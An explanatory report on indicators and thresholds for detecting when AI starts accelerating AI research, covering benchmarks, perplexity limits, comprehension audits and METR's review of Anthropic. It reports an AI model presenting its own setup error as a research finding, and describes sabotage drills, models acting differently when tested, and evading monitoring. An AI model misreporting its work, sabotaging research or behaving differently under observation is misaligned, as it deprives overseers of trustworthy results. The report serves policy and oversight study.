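Five of the metrics come from experiments. One is AI's score on ordinary benchmarks of research skill, and the other four cover things those scores leave out. A company can give the same tasks to AI alone, to people alone and to mixed teams, which shows whether people still add anything. It can instruct an AI system to sabotage an experiment and record how often the company's monitoring catches the attempt. It can test whether a model misbehaves without being told to. It can also calculate how much less computing power a given score requires than it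 did a year earlier, which tracks the pace of progress but doesn't show how much of it is due to AI.

Two metrics rely on staff surveys. One covers how researchers use AI and how much they say it helps them. The other covers AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run or dividing computing power among teams. Staff would report, for instance, whether AI drew up the options and whether they adopted its recommendation largely unchanged. A benchmark might show that AI gives good advice on such decisions, but not that a company has begun to follow that advice.

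Three more indicators come from daily operations. Software could record how researchers divide their time, and a shift from writing code to reviewing AI's work would be strong evidence of automation. A company could also track how much of its AI-produced code and analysis has defects, and count the incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert real research. Benchmarks are a poor guide to such behavior because they run outside normal work, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested and act differently.

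The last four describe the organization: the number of researchers and the spread of their performance, the division of computing power, the capital share, and the list of actions that AI may take without a person's approval. These can show that a company relies on AI even for work that no benchmark covers. If AI may start large training runs without review, the company has delegated an important decision, regardless of its models' benchmark scores. Headcount is harder to interpret because it could fall as AI replaces people, or rise as people become more valuable while the work still depends on them.

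Four of the 14 indicators concern only how much oversight AI research needs or how much people can and do provide. These are the sabotage drills, the misbehavior tests, the defect rates and the subversion incidents. They help a government judge how dangerous an acceleration would be, but they don't belong in a score meant to detect one.

### What CSET and the Institute for Progress add

CSET focuses more on what AI still can't do. Its indicators include how well AI handles "messy" tasks, which have vague instructions or no clear measure of success, and whether it can keep learning new facts and skills on the job. CSET also ranks research skills in levels, from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy. There may be little data on the top levels until shortly before full automation, so CSET suggests measuring how fast AI moves through the lower ones.

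Inside companies, CSET would compare the computing power used for AI-designed experiments with the amount used for human-designed ones. It would also track the gap between a company's internal and public models, and whether the company lays off junior engineers while hiring research scientists. If researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do, however, CSET would take that as a sign that people may remain necessary for longer. CSET marks only three indicators as both especially valuable and feasible to collect now: AI's performance on long tasks, the measured pace of AI R&D, and the impressions of researchers at the companies.

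The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, builds on this list. It wants companies to break down their progress by cause, including pretraining, reinforcement learning, better algorithms and better data. It also asks for reports on incidents and risk management, and for the documents that set out how a company wants its models to behave.

However, IFP opposes legal mandates for the technical indicators and would reserve mandates mainly for risk management, incidents and whistleblower protection. Voluntary reporting may be reasonable for research, but it wouldn't support a warning trigger, because a company could stop publishing a number as it neared the threshold. IFP does want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to write guidelines with risk thresholds and "if-then" commitments as contingency planning, but it doesn't recommend that anyone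 commit to them yet.

### The case for a bright line

Composite indicators are easy to dispute. If seven of the ten measures a government tracks have risen sharply, a company whose next release depends on the outcome will point to the other three, and officials who would rather not act can agree with it. A single threshold published a year earlier makes this harder and gives the company time to prepare. Checking one number also takes much less work than collecting ten.

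Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, that combining several imperfect signals matters more than any single metric. They also want concrete triggers for a government to revise its plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. A government can do both by monitoring many signals and requiring a decision when any of a few thresholds is crossed.

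Even a threshold of 50% needs careful wording. In August 2026, Anthropic's figure for work that AI mostly completes from a high-level request, while a person supervises and approves, was 26%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the company's figure for work in which AI at least collaborates was above 90%. Whether Anthropic had crossed the RAND threshold depends on what "substantially" means. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, has a similar weakness. According to IFP, it would require a report on an internal model that has shown, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" advanced AI research. The bill describes the right event, but a company could argue for months about what "materially" means.

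Making the line more precise has a drawback too. Bodkin and colleagues quote an AI researcher, one of 25 surveyed, who thought that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger of an intelligence explosion. A recent dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic over a very precise measure supports this view.

### Perplexity as a common limit

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's perplexity measurements, data that companies rarely disclose.

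Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. At a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, so lower is better. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, when a model learns from a very large body of text, and before reinforcement learning trains it to solve problems and write code.

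*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It can also show a change in the pace of progress. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Because the text came from OpenAI's codebase, the result shows that the models got better at predicting that kind of material, but not that they got better at research.

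Under the proposal, developers could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a similar call for agreed limits on November 30, with safeguards required before each step. These limits would restrict companies rather than warn a government, but a government could use the same number as a warning trigger.

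Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the details in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The most basic drawback is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A trigger set between those two losses would have been set off by GPT-4.5 but not by the more capable o3.

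Kaplan also argues that a company could easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. For example, it could save some of its best training text until after the measurement. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The objection about reinforcement learning applies less to a warning trigger, because a company has less reason to redesign its training to avoid sending a notice than to avoid a halt.

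A common loss threshold also faces a practical obstacle. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. A common threshold would need a shared set of text that an outside body kept secret so that companies couldn't train on it. A government could instead look for a sharp change of slope in each company's curve, though a company could disguise one by changing its test text.

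Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI R&D. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also considers perplexity a good candidate for one metric among several. Since OpenAI's proposal also mentioned other measurements, the two companies differ mainly over how much to rely on loss. Loss is useful evidence about pretraining, but Kaplan's examples are convincing evidence that a government relying on it alone would miss much of what makes a model good at research.

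### Designing a measure that is hard to game

Other proposals would slow AI development by limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to making AI more capable. That share is also a single number, and companies could lower it by relabeling their work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) therefore want a definition that still works when companies do this and is simple enough for most experts to apply the same way. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. The simplest definition would count everything a company does, but it would give the company no credit for moving computing power to safety research or to serving customers.

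Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error in such a measure to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%. A 6% error would hardly matter for a change that large, but it could hide a narrow crossing of a threshold.

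Several measures are harder to game than one if the company has to distort each separately. A company could easily raise its model's loss, but it would also have to do badly on an outside coding test and persuade its staff to understate how much AI helps them. If all the measures come from the same company logs, though, one change in how the company labels its work could lower them all.

### Ways of combining indicators

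A government could warn when any one indicator passes its threshold, when all of them do, or when a majority do. It could also give each indicator a weight and warn when the total passes a set score, or let a panel of experts decide.

Suppose three indicators each catch 70% of real accelerations and give a false alarm in 10% of cases when none is coming, and their errors are independent. Warning when at least one indicator is triggered would catch 97% of real accelerations, because the probability that all three miss one is 0.3³, or 2.7%. But the false alarm rate would rise to 27%, because the probability that none of the three gives a false alarm is 0.9³, or 73%.

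For a rule of two out of three, the chance of catching a real case is the chance that exactly two go off plus the chance that all three do:

3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784

Replacing 0.7 with 0.1 and 0.3 with 0.9 gives the false alarm rate, 2.8%. Requiring all three indicators gives a detection rate of 0.7³ and a false alarm rate of 0.1³. The last two columns of the table show the results if the indicators are only partly independent and act as a single indicator in half of all cases.

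| Rule | Real cases caught, independent | False alarms, independent | Real cases caught, half shared | False alarms, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 70% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 97% | 27% | 84% | 19% |
| Two of three | 78% | 3% | 74% | 6% |
| All three | 34% | 0.1% | 52% | 5% |

When the indicators are independent, requiring two out of three misses fewer real cases and gives fewer false alarms than relying on a single indicator. Warning on any one suits a modest response, such as ordering more tests, while requiring all three would miss most real cases. When the indicators are half shared, two out of three is still better than a single indicator, but it gives more than twice as many false alarms as it does when they are independent. If the indicators always moved together, every rule would perform the same as a single indicator.

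Indicators can move together because they share a cause. If a company buys many more chips, it may run more agents, spend a larger share of its budget on computing and train better models. All three indicators would then rise because of the added chips, even if AI were doing no more of the research.

Sharing a data source particularly limits how many real cases a set of indicators can catch. Suppose there is a one in five chance that an acceleration doesn't show up in a company's logs, perhaps because the company recorded its research agents as product testing. Indicators taken from those logs could then catch at most 80% of real cases, no matter how many were used, even though adding more would make the evidence look stronger.

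Choosing indicators that draw on different sources is therefore better than collecting as many as possible. CSET's three most practical indicators do fairly well here, because results on long tasks can come from an outside evaluator, the pace of R&D from company measurements, and researchers' impressions from interviews. Chan and colleagues add that outsiders can estimate headcount and the division of computing power from public sources. Even so, one powerful new model could affect all of these indicators at once. The rates of 70% and 10% are also invented, and nobody knows the true ones because there has been no intelligence explosion to test the indicators on.

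That lack of past cases is an even bigger problem for a weighted score. Suppose a coding test is at 140% of its threshold, a test of whole projects at 60% and a measure of AI labor at 90%. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a total of 106%, which triggers a warning, while equal weights give about 97%, which doesn't. With no past cases to show which weights are right, companies and officials would argue about the weights instead of the evidence.

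A weighted score can also hide the most important change. Chan and colleagues warn that AI might automate nearly all research tasks while people still do one that limits progress, such as setting the overall direction. Automating that last task could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics. A majority rule has the same weakness unless one of its indicators covers that task.

Experts could notice such a case, or one that nobody anticipated when choosing the indicators, but they may not agree on what they see. At CSET's workshop, those who expected fast progress and those who expected slow progress could both explain away evidence against their view. They disagreed about whether a bottleneck would last or become the next source of rapid growth. Sarma and colleagues similarly find that people with the same training, organization and data often reach very different conclusions.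 A panel of experts could usefully add warnings that the fixed rule missed, but letting it cancel warnings would bring back the arguments that the rule is meant to prevent.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues objected in October 2026 that automation metrics don't show when to act. Chan and colleagues' 14 metrics have no value at which the risk becomes excessive. OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on their use of AI, but neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits.

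Their alternative is to test whether people still understand the research. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The staff get little notice and can't use AI to produce their answers. Together they must thoroughly understand the design, the code and the process, and be familiar with the results. They don't have to explain a model's behavior beyond what is generally known in the field.

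The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must stop releasing any system that depends on the work, even internally, until its staff can show that they understand the work. Repeated failures would suspend the responsible team's authority to release anything and require it to withdraw affected releases.

Bodkin and colleagues offer some evidence that human attention is declining. They counted human reviewers' comments per line of code in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for contributions with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other contributions. Reviewers may comment less for other reasons, and open-source projects differ from frontier companies. No company has tried the audits yet, and the paper acknowledges that the grading standards are immature and that auditors may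 depend on the companies they examine.

An audit does provide the missing threshold, but for a different danger, that a company loses track of its own code. A company could fail the audit without getting any faster, or double its speed and still pass because its staff understood everything. A government could therefore use audits alongside a measure of speed, but not in place of one.

To use these audits as a warning about a whole company, a government would also need to decide how many failures should trigger the warning. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 25% of a company's work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a company where only 5% would fail, the same number of audits still has a 58% chance of finding one. Requiring three failures would distinguish the two companies better. It would flag the first 84% of the time and the second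 only 5% of the time.

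## The case against fixing a milestone now

A government could choose not to fix a milestone yet. Some people who lean that way think rapid acceleration is so unlikely that any trigger would mostly give false alarms. Others think it is possible but doubt that today's evidence can distinguish it from slower progress. Still others worry that a milestone fixed now would turn into bad regulation or favor some companies over others. Most of them were arguing about company claims, forecasts or proposed laws rather than warning triggers, and several want governments to start preparing.

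### Rapid acceleration may be unlikely

In June 2026 Anthropic called for an option to slow or pause frontier AI development, citing how much of its code Claude was writing. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quoted two academics who disagreed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said, "I don't really see the cause for concern." He expects AI to keep progressing, possibly faster, and thinks the code figures show that it is helpful rather than "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train".

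According to CSET, some observers compare AI research tools to modern programming languages, which spare people from writing machine code. Compilers, the programs that translate a programming language into machine code, produce nearly all machine code, and people use them to build better compilers. The comparison with compilers strengthens the critics' case, because a trigger based on the share of machine code written by software would have gone off decades ago, and no intelligence explosion followed. But AI may take over decisions about what to build, which compilers never did.

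Ege Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a startup that makes training data for automating software engineering. He sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast debate from November. Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate and one of the writers of *AI 2027*, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%.

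Even Erdil's figure doesn't imply that most warnings would be false, so the objection is strong only against a poor indicator. The hypothetical indicator from the previous section catches 70% of real accelerations and gives a false alarm in 10% of other cases. If 20 out of 100 possible futures contained an explosion, it would catch 14 of them and give eight false alarms in the other 80, so about 64% of its warnings would be right. False alarms would outnumber correct warnings only if the chance of an explosion were below one in eight, or if the indicator were worse. With a false alarm rate of 40%, for example, there would be 32 false alarms for every 14 correct warnings.

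Erdil used to be more skeptical. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, published around the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, he said that AI was "very far" from doing even fairly simple software engineering tasks on its own. Models can now finish tasks that take a person a work week. His other argument in that article, that automating research effort achieves little without more computing power, is still unresolved.

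Patel asked three researchers who expect fast progress what the most likely reason would be if no intelligence explosion had happened by 2036. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese account of the conversation, reports that OpenAI co-founder John Schulman pointed to a recurring cycle. A new model amazes people, but after a while it starts to seem dull because it lacks judgment in research and engineering. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, which runs a platform for training models, suggested that present methods could reach a limit and that present AI might be unable to invent the new method needed to get past it. His example of such an invention was the move from training AI on games to training it to predict the next token in huge amounts of text, which he credited to human intuition rather than to optimizing a known score.

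All three still considered a tenfold rise in AI researchers' productivity within two years quite plausible. If they are right about both the rise and the stall, a trigger based on productivity would go off even though no explosion followed.

It is also unclear how an acceleration inside AI companies would affect everyone else. Some participants in CSET's workshop thought that AI capable of automating AI research would be good at most other things too. Others thought it would need costly new data and slow trial and error in each new field, such as biomedicine or manufacturing. In that case, a warning could be accurate about AI research and still come well before any large effect on the outside world. CSET notes that this lag could give governments time to respond.

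### Epoch AI's employee standard

Epoch AI's tests on its own work support the view that AI is further from replacing researchers than benchmarks suggest. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks from the organization's regular work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would. Each had one attempt at each task and no human help.

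Epoch AI graded the AI models' output by hand, according to its profile page for the lead researcher, *Kelly Hong*. The score was the share of Epoch AI's requirements for human work that a model's output met, and 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch AI would have rejected the work or asked for revisions on every task if an employee had submitted it.

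The models did better at coding and data analysis than at designing experiments and interpreting results. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A company automating its AI research that acted on such a finding would base its next experiments on a setup error.

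None of the six models in Hong's November test met the standard either, although two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led Epoch AI's general index of capability. A trigger based on such an index could therefore go off while the best models still could not do a small research organization's work unaided.

The test measures whether AI can replace an employee, which is a stricter standard than whether it speeds one up. A researcher who repairs a flawed AI draft may still finish sooner than one who starts from nothing. A score of 65% doesn't mean AI is two thirds of the way to automating the work, because models may have met the easier requirements first. Progress can be sudden under this standard, since a task is worth handing over only once the output is good enough. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable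 chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

### The evidence may not tell the scenarios apart

Someone who accepts that an intelligence explosion is possible can still object that nobody would recognize the approach to one. CSET brought researchers, forecasters and policy experts together for a day and a half in July 2025 and found that they had different pictures of how automation would proceed:

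- **Explosion:** AI automates a growing share of the research, each gain speeds up the next, and bottlenecks give way.
- **Fizzle:** AI automates more and more of the research, but the results are too small to sustain the acceleration, and capabilities level off early.
- **Amdahl's law:** some tasks resist automation, and the people doing them limit the overall pace.
- **Expanding pie:** progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do, so they remain central even if it is fast.

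In all four pictures, AI's share of research tasks rises for a while. People who expect fast progress see this as a sign that AI will soon automate the rest. Others expect slow progress because AI is taking over the tasks that are easiest to specify and grade, so they think a rapid rise only means that AI will reach the next obstacle sooner.

Amdahl's law shows why the share of research work that AI has automated doesn't by itself determine how much research will speed up. If AI could never do the last 20% of the work, research could reach at most five times its old speed, whereas it could keep accelerating if AI could do all of it. The two cases would look the same until the share reached 80%, so a government that fixed its trigger at 50% would issue the same warning in both.

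People's experience of using AI at work is just as hard to interpret. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader who uses AI every day objects that he sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel agrees that the models' inability to learn on the job makes them less productive, but he still expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 2030.

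Some disagreements do get settled. Participants who expected slow progress could point out that the models of the time struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the models to the computer. Mantell and Stewart report that by October 2026, leading models had gone in six months from struggling to beat *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of their runs at base difficulty. The strategy game requires them to click the right things on a screen, so the difficulty had largely disappeared, at least for this game. But this hardly settles the larger question of timing, since Erdil expects AI to beat any game on the online store Steam by 2027 and still puts full automation at 2040.

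Chan and colleagues propose a more useful quantity, the returns to research effort, or r. It compares how fast AI adds research labor, once research is fully automated, with how fast good ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at the same rate if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, which would point toward an explosion if nothing else limited progress. These estimates rely on little data and simplified models, so a skeptic can reasonably wait for better ones. But better estimates require companies to disclose how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labor. Because the uncertainty is partly a result of the lack of reporting, it is a weak reason not to ask for any.

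### The line itself could do harm

The political objection is that AI companies' warnings may serve their own interests, and it applies however likely an intelligence explosion is. Axios reported in December 2026, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's plan for frontier AI legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. Scientific American had described a similar suspicion in June. Anthropic's call for an option to pause came days after it had confidentially filed to go public, and shortly after a funding round that valued it at close to $1 trillion. Skeptics could see the call as a business strategy that draws regulators' attention to the frontier while the company keeps racing toward it.

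Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except one it favored. Sacks accuses companies of misusing the rules, while this warning is about officials, but the same trigger could allow either. Suppose a law made companies pause automated research for 90 days once AI did half of it. If the law exempted a company that had already passed that mark, its rivals would have to stop while it carried on.

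A vague threshold would make favoritism easier, because officials could decide on much the same evidence that one company had crossed it and another hadn't. A precise threshold would reduce that risk, but it is more likely to become outdated, and changing a law can take years. A 2024 law based on reproducing published papers, for example, would already be out of date. Worries about favoritism and about being stuck with outdated rules therefore call for different designs, and someone who has both worries has a better case for waiting than someone who has only one.

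### Starting with disclosure

These objections are strongest when a warning leads to costly restrictions. A trigger can start by requiring only disclosure. A company that crosses it might have to send a regulator monthly figures on its research spending, use of AI labor and pace of progress. A false alarm would then waste some staff time and auditors' fees. People who suspect hype should want those figures, since they would let outsiders check the company's claims. Researchers also need them to estimate r.

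Disclosure doesn't fully resolve the political objection. Large companies can afford auditors more easily than small ones, and a legislature might later attach restrictions to a threshold it chose only for reporting. An expiry date perhaps two years out and a separate vote before any restriction would reduce that danger. Applying the same test to every frontier company, including those already past the threshold, would make favoritism harder.

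Waiting for experts to agree also sets a threshold, and probably a late one. Someone who thinks people will always have to set the direction of research has little reason to change their mind until AI does that too, and by then most of the acceleration may have happened. Legislation adds further delay, as with the Illinois audits, which don't start until 2028. Chan and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking.

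How much harm delay could do depends partly on how soon an intelligence explosion could come. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview with Patel (2026), he gave a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Erdil's estimate is much lower, but he agrees with Kokotajlo that the world needs a workable plan. Most participants in CSET's workshop likewise thought governments should prepare now, although they disagreed widely about the odds.

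Giansiracusa raises a different problem. He says a slowdown is "literally impossible" because some companies would never agree to it. If he is right, a warning can't lead to a coordinated pause. A government could still respond to the warning by activating an emergency plan or requiring companies under its authority to run automated research on isolated networks, since neither measure needs every company's consent.

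### What would change a skeptic's mind

Evidence about work that is hard to specify and grade is the most likely to persuade skeptics. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on such work by giving them real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People judge whether the results are at least as good as a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index launched and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Better software around the models accounts for some of the rise, and few of the projects resemble AI research. But a skeptic who thinks AI can't do paid work to a client's standard should find a sixfold increase harder to dismiss than another high benchmark score.

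| Reason for doubt | Observation that would weaken it | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI handles only well-specified tasks | Models meet Epoch AI's standard for designing experiments and interpreting results | None of six models met the employee standard in November |
| Skill on benchmarks doesn't carry over to paid work | AI completes most freelance projects to a professional standard | 15.8%, up from 2.5% |
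| Progress will keep requiring new human work | Researchers stop finding important tasks that AI can't take over | AI did 26% of Anthropic's R&D with only high-level supervision |
| Automated research will fizzle | Company data put r clearly above 1 | Central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, from limited data |
| Present methods will hit a ceiling | AI invents a new approach to training that works at full scale | O'Neill considers it an open question |

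A government should ask skeptics to commit to such observations beforehand, because afterward both camps can find an explanation for whatever happened. The skeptic also has to consider the observations unlikely. Erdil's prediction about video games wouldn't work, since he expects it to come true. A government could instead ask him what AI would have to do by the end of 2027 for him to raise his estimate from 20% to 50%, and make that one of the events that trigger disclosure.

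## Whether a crossing can be recognised: Anthropic's factor of two

Committing to a milestone in advance settles an argument only if people can later agree on whether AI has reached it. Anthropic's own policy set a threshold of AI doubling the speed of the company's research, which Anthropic was approaching in 2026. In August it reported publicly that AI had not yet done so. In November METR, which had read a private version of that report, thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July.

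### A doubling with conditions

Anthropic first set a separate threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in March 2025. Version 3.0 of its policy compared progress with the average for 2018 to 2024, but the version in force since July 2026 uses a different baseline. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the new test is met only if Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

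Because an expectation is enough, Anthropic could cross the threshold before any measurement showed a doubling. A plausible case that AI was the cause is also enough, without proof.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls a doubling "a potential early warning". Crossing the threshold would not mean that an intelligence explosion had begun. The company is most concerned about a much larger danger, in which automated research improves AI in one year by as much as a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in training compute would.

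The policy lists four safeguards that Anthropic plans to complete by the time it reaches the threshold:

- ambitious security projects to protect its systems against the best-equipped attackers
- complete logs of important AI development work, which AI would search for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or models
- systematic tests of whether Claude behaves as intended, including study of its internal workings
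- an internal team that is better at getting around the safeguards on its products than all the outsiders in its bug bounty program

None of the four involves telling a government. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was not close to finishing them and that they would not be enough anyway. Unfinished safeguards give the company a reason to read the threshold strictly. Mowshowitz expects that if a leading company crossed a line in a way that seemed harmless, it would change the line or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects that it would act on an obvious danger that the line had missed.

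Anthropic had already struggled to apply its lower threshold, for AI that could automate entry-level research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but it admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment required more subjective judgment than it would like. It had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. A government could likewise make a company's duties begin when nobody can confidently rule out a crossing.

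### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic's August risk report covers its models as of July 15, including one for internal use only. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research but not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

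The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false. But readers would reasonably assume from "not yet" that the company knew whether it had crossed the threshold, and the private version shows that it didn't know.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5, sixteen weeks after the date the risk report covers. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 15 models was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had crossed the early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger does. METR (2026) had been more critical of the February risk report, which it thought did not adequately support its conclusion.

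### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The review came out of a larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that between August 12 and October 29, METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the study and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees.

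Anthropic gave them data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computing power used for each. They also saw internal models' benchmark scores, the company's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

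Anthropic had invited METR in. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Associated Press) that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. A company that disliked METR's findings could choose not to invite it back.

### How test scores become a multiple

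METR's main public measurement uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Because models soon outgrow any single benchmark, the index combines many of them by estimating how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is, using a curve of this form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, a score of 130.

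Epoch AI scores OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, at 128.8 and the February 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 135.8. That is a rise of seven points in just under nine months, or about 9.5 points a year. But the scores have wide ranges, from 124.2 to 130.7 for GPT-4o and from 132.7 to 137.6 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the rise could be as small as 2 points or as large as 13. Estimating a rate of progress therefore requires fitting a line to the scores of many models.

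Anthropic calculates its own version, called AECI, which probably draws on a larger set of internal benchmarks. It can also include models that the public has never seen. METR compared how steeply AECI scores rose before and after October 2025:

progress multiple = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025

If scores had risen by 10 points a year in the first period and by 19 in the second, the multiple would be 1.9.

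This assumes that a point means the same amount of progress at every level of the scale. If the newest benchmarks separated strong models more widely than the older ones separated weak models, the line would get steeper even if progress had not sped up. Whether progress appears to accelerate can also depend on the measure used. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI capabilities generally, it found one on three metrics but no sign of one on a fourth, which it had built from a single benchmark.

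### METR's estimates

| Basis of the estimate | Progress multiple |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent speedup is measurement error. Alternatively, other developers may have tuned their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic did, which would make 1.4 the misleading number.

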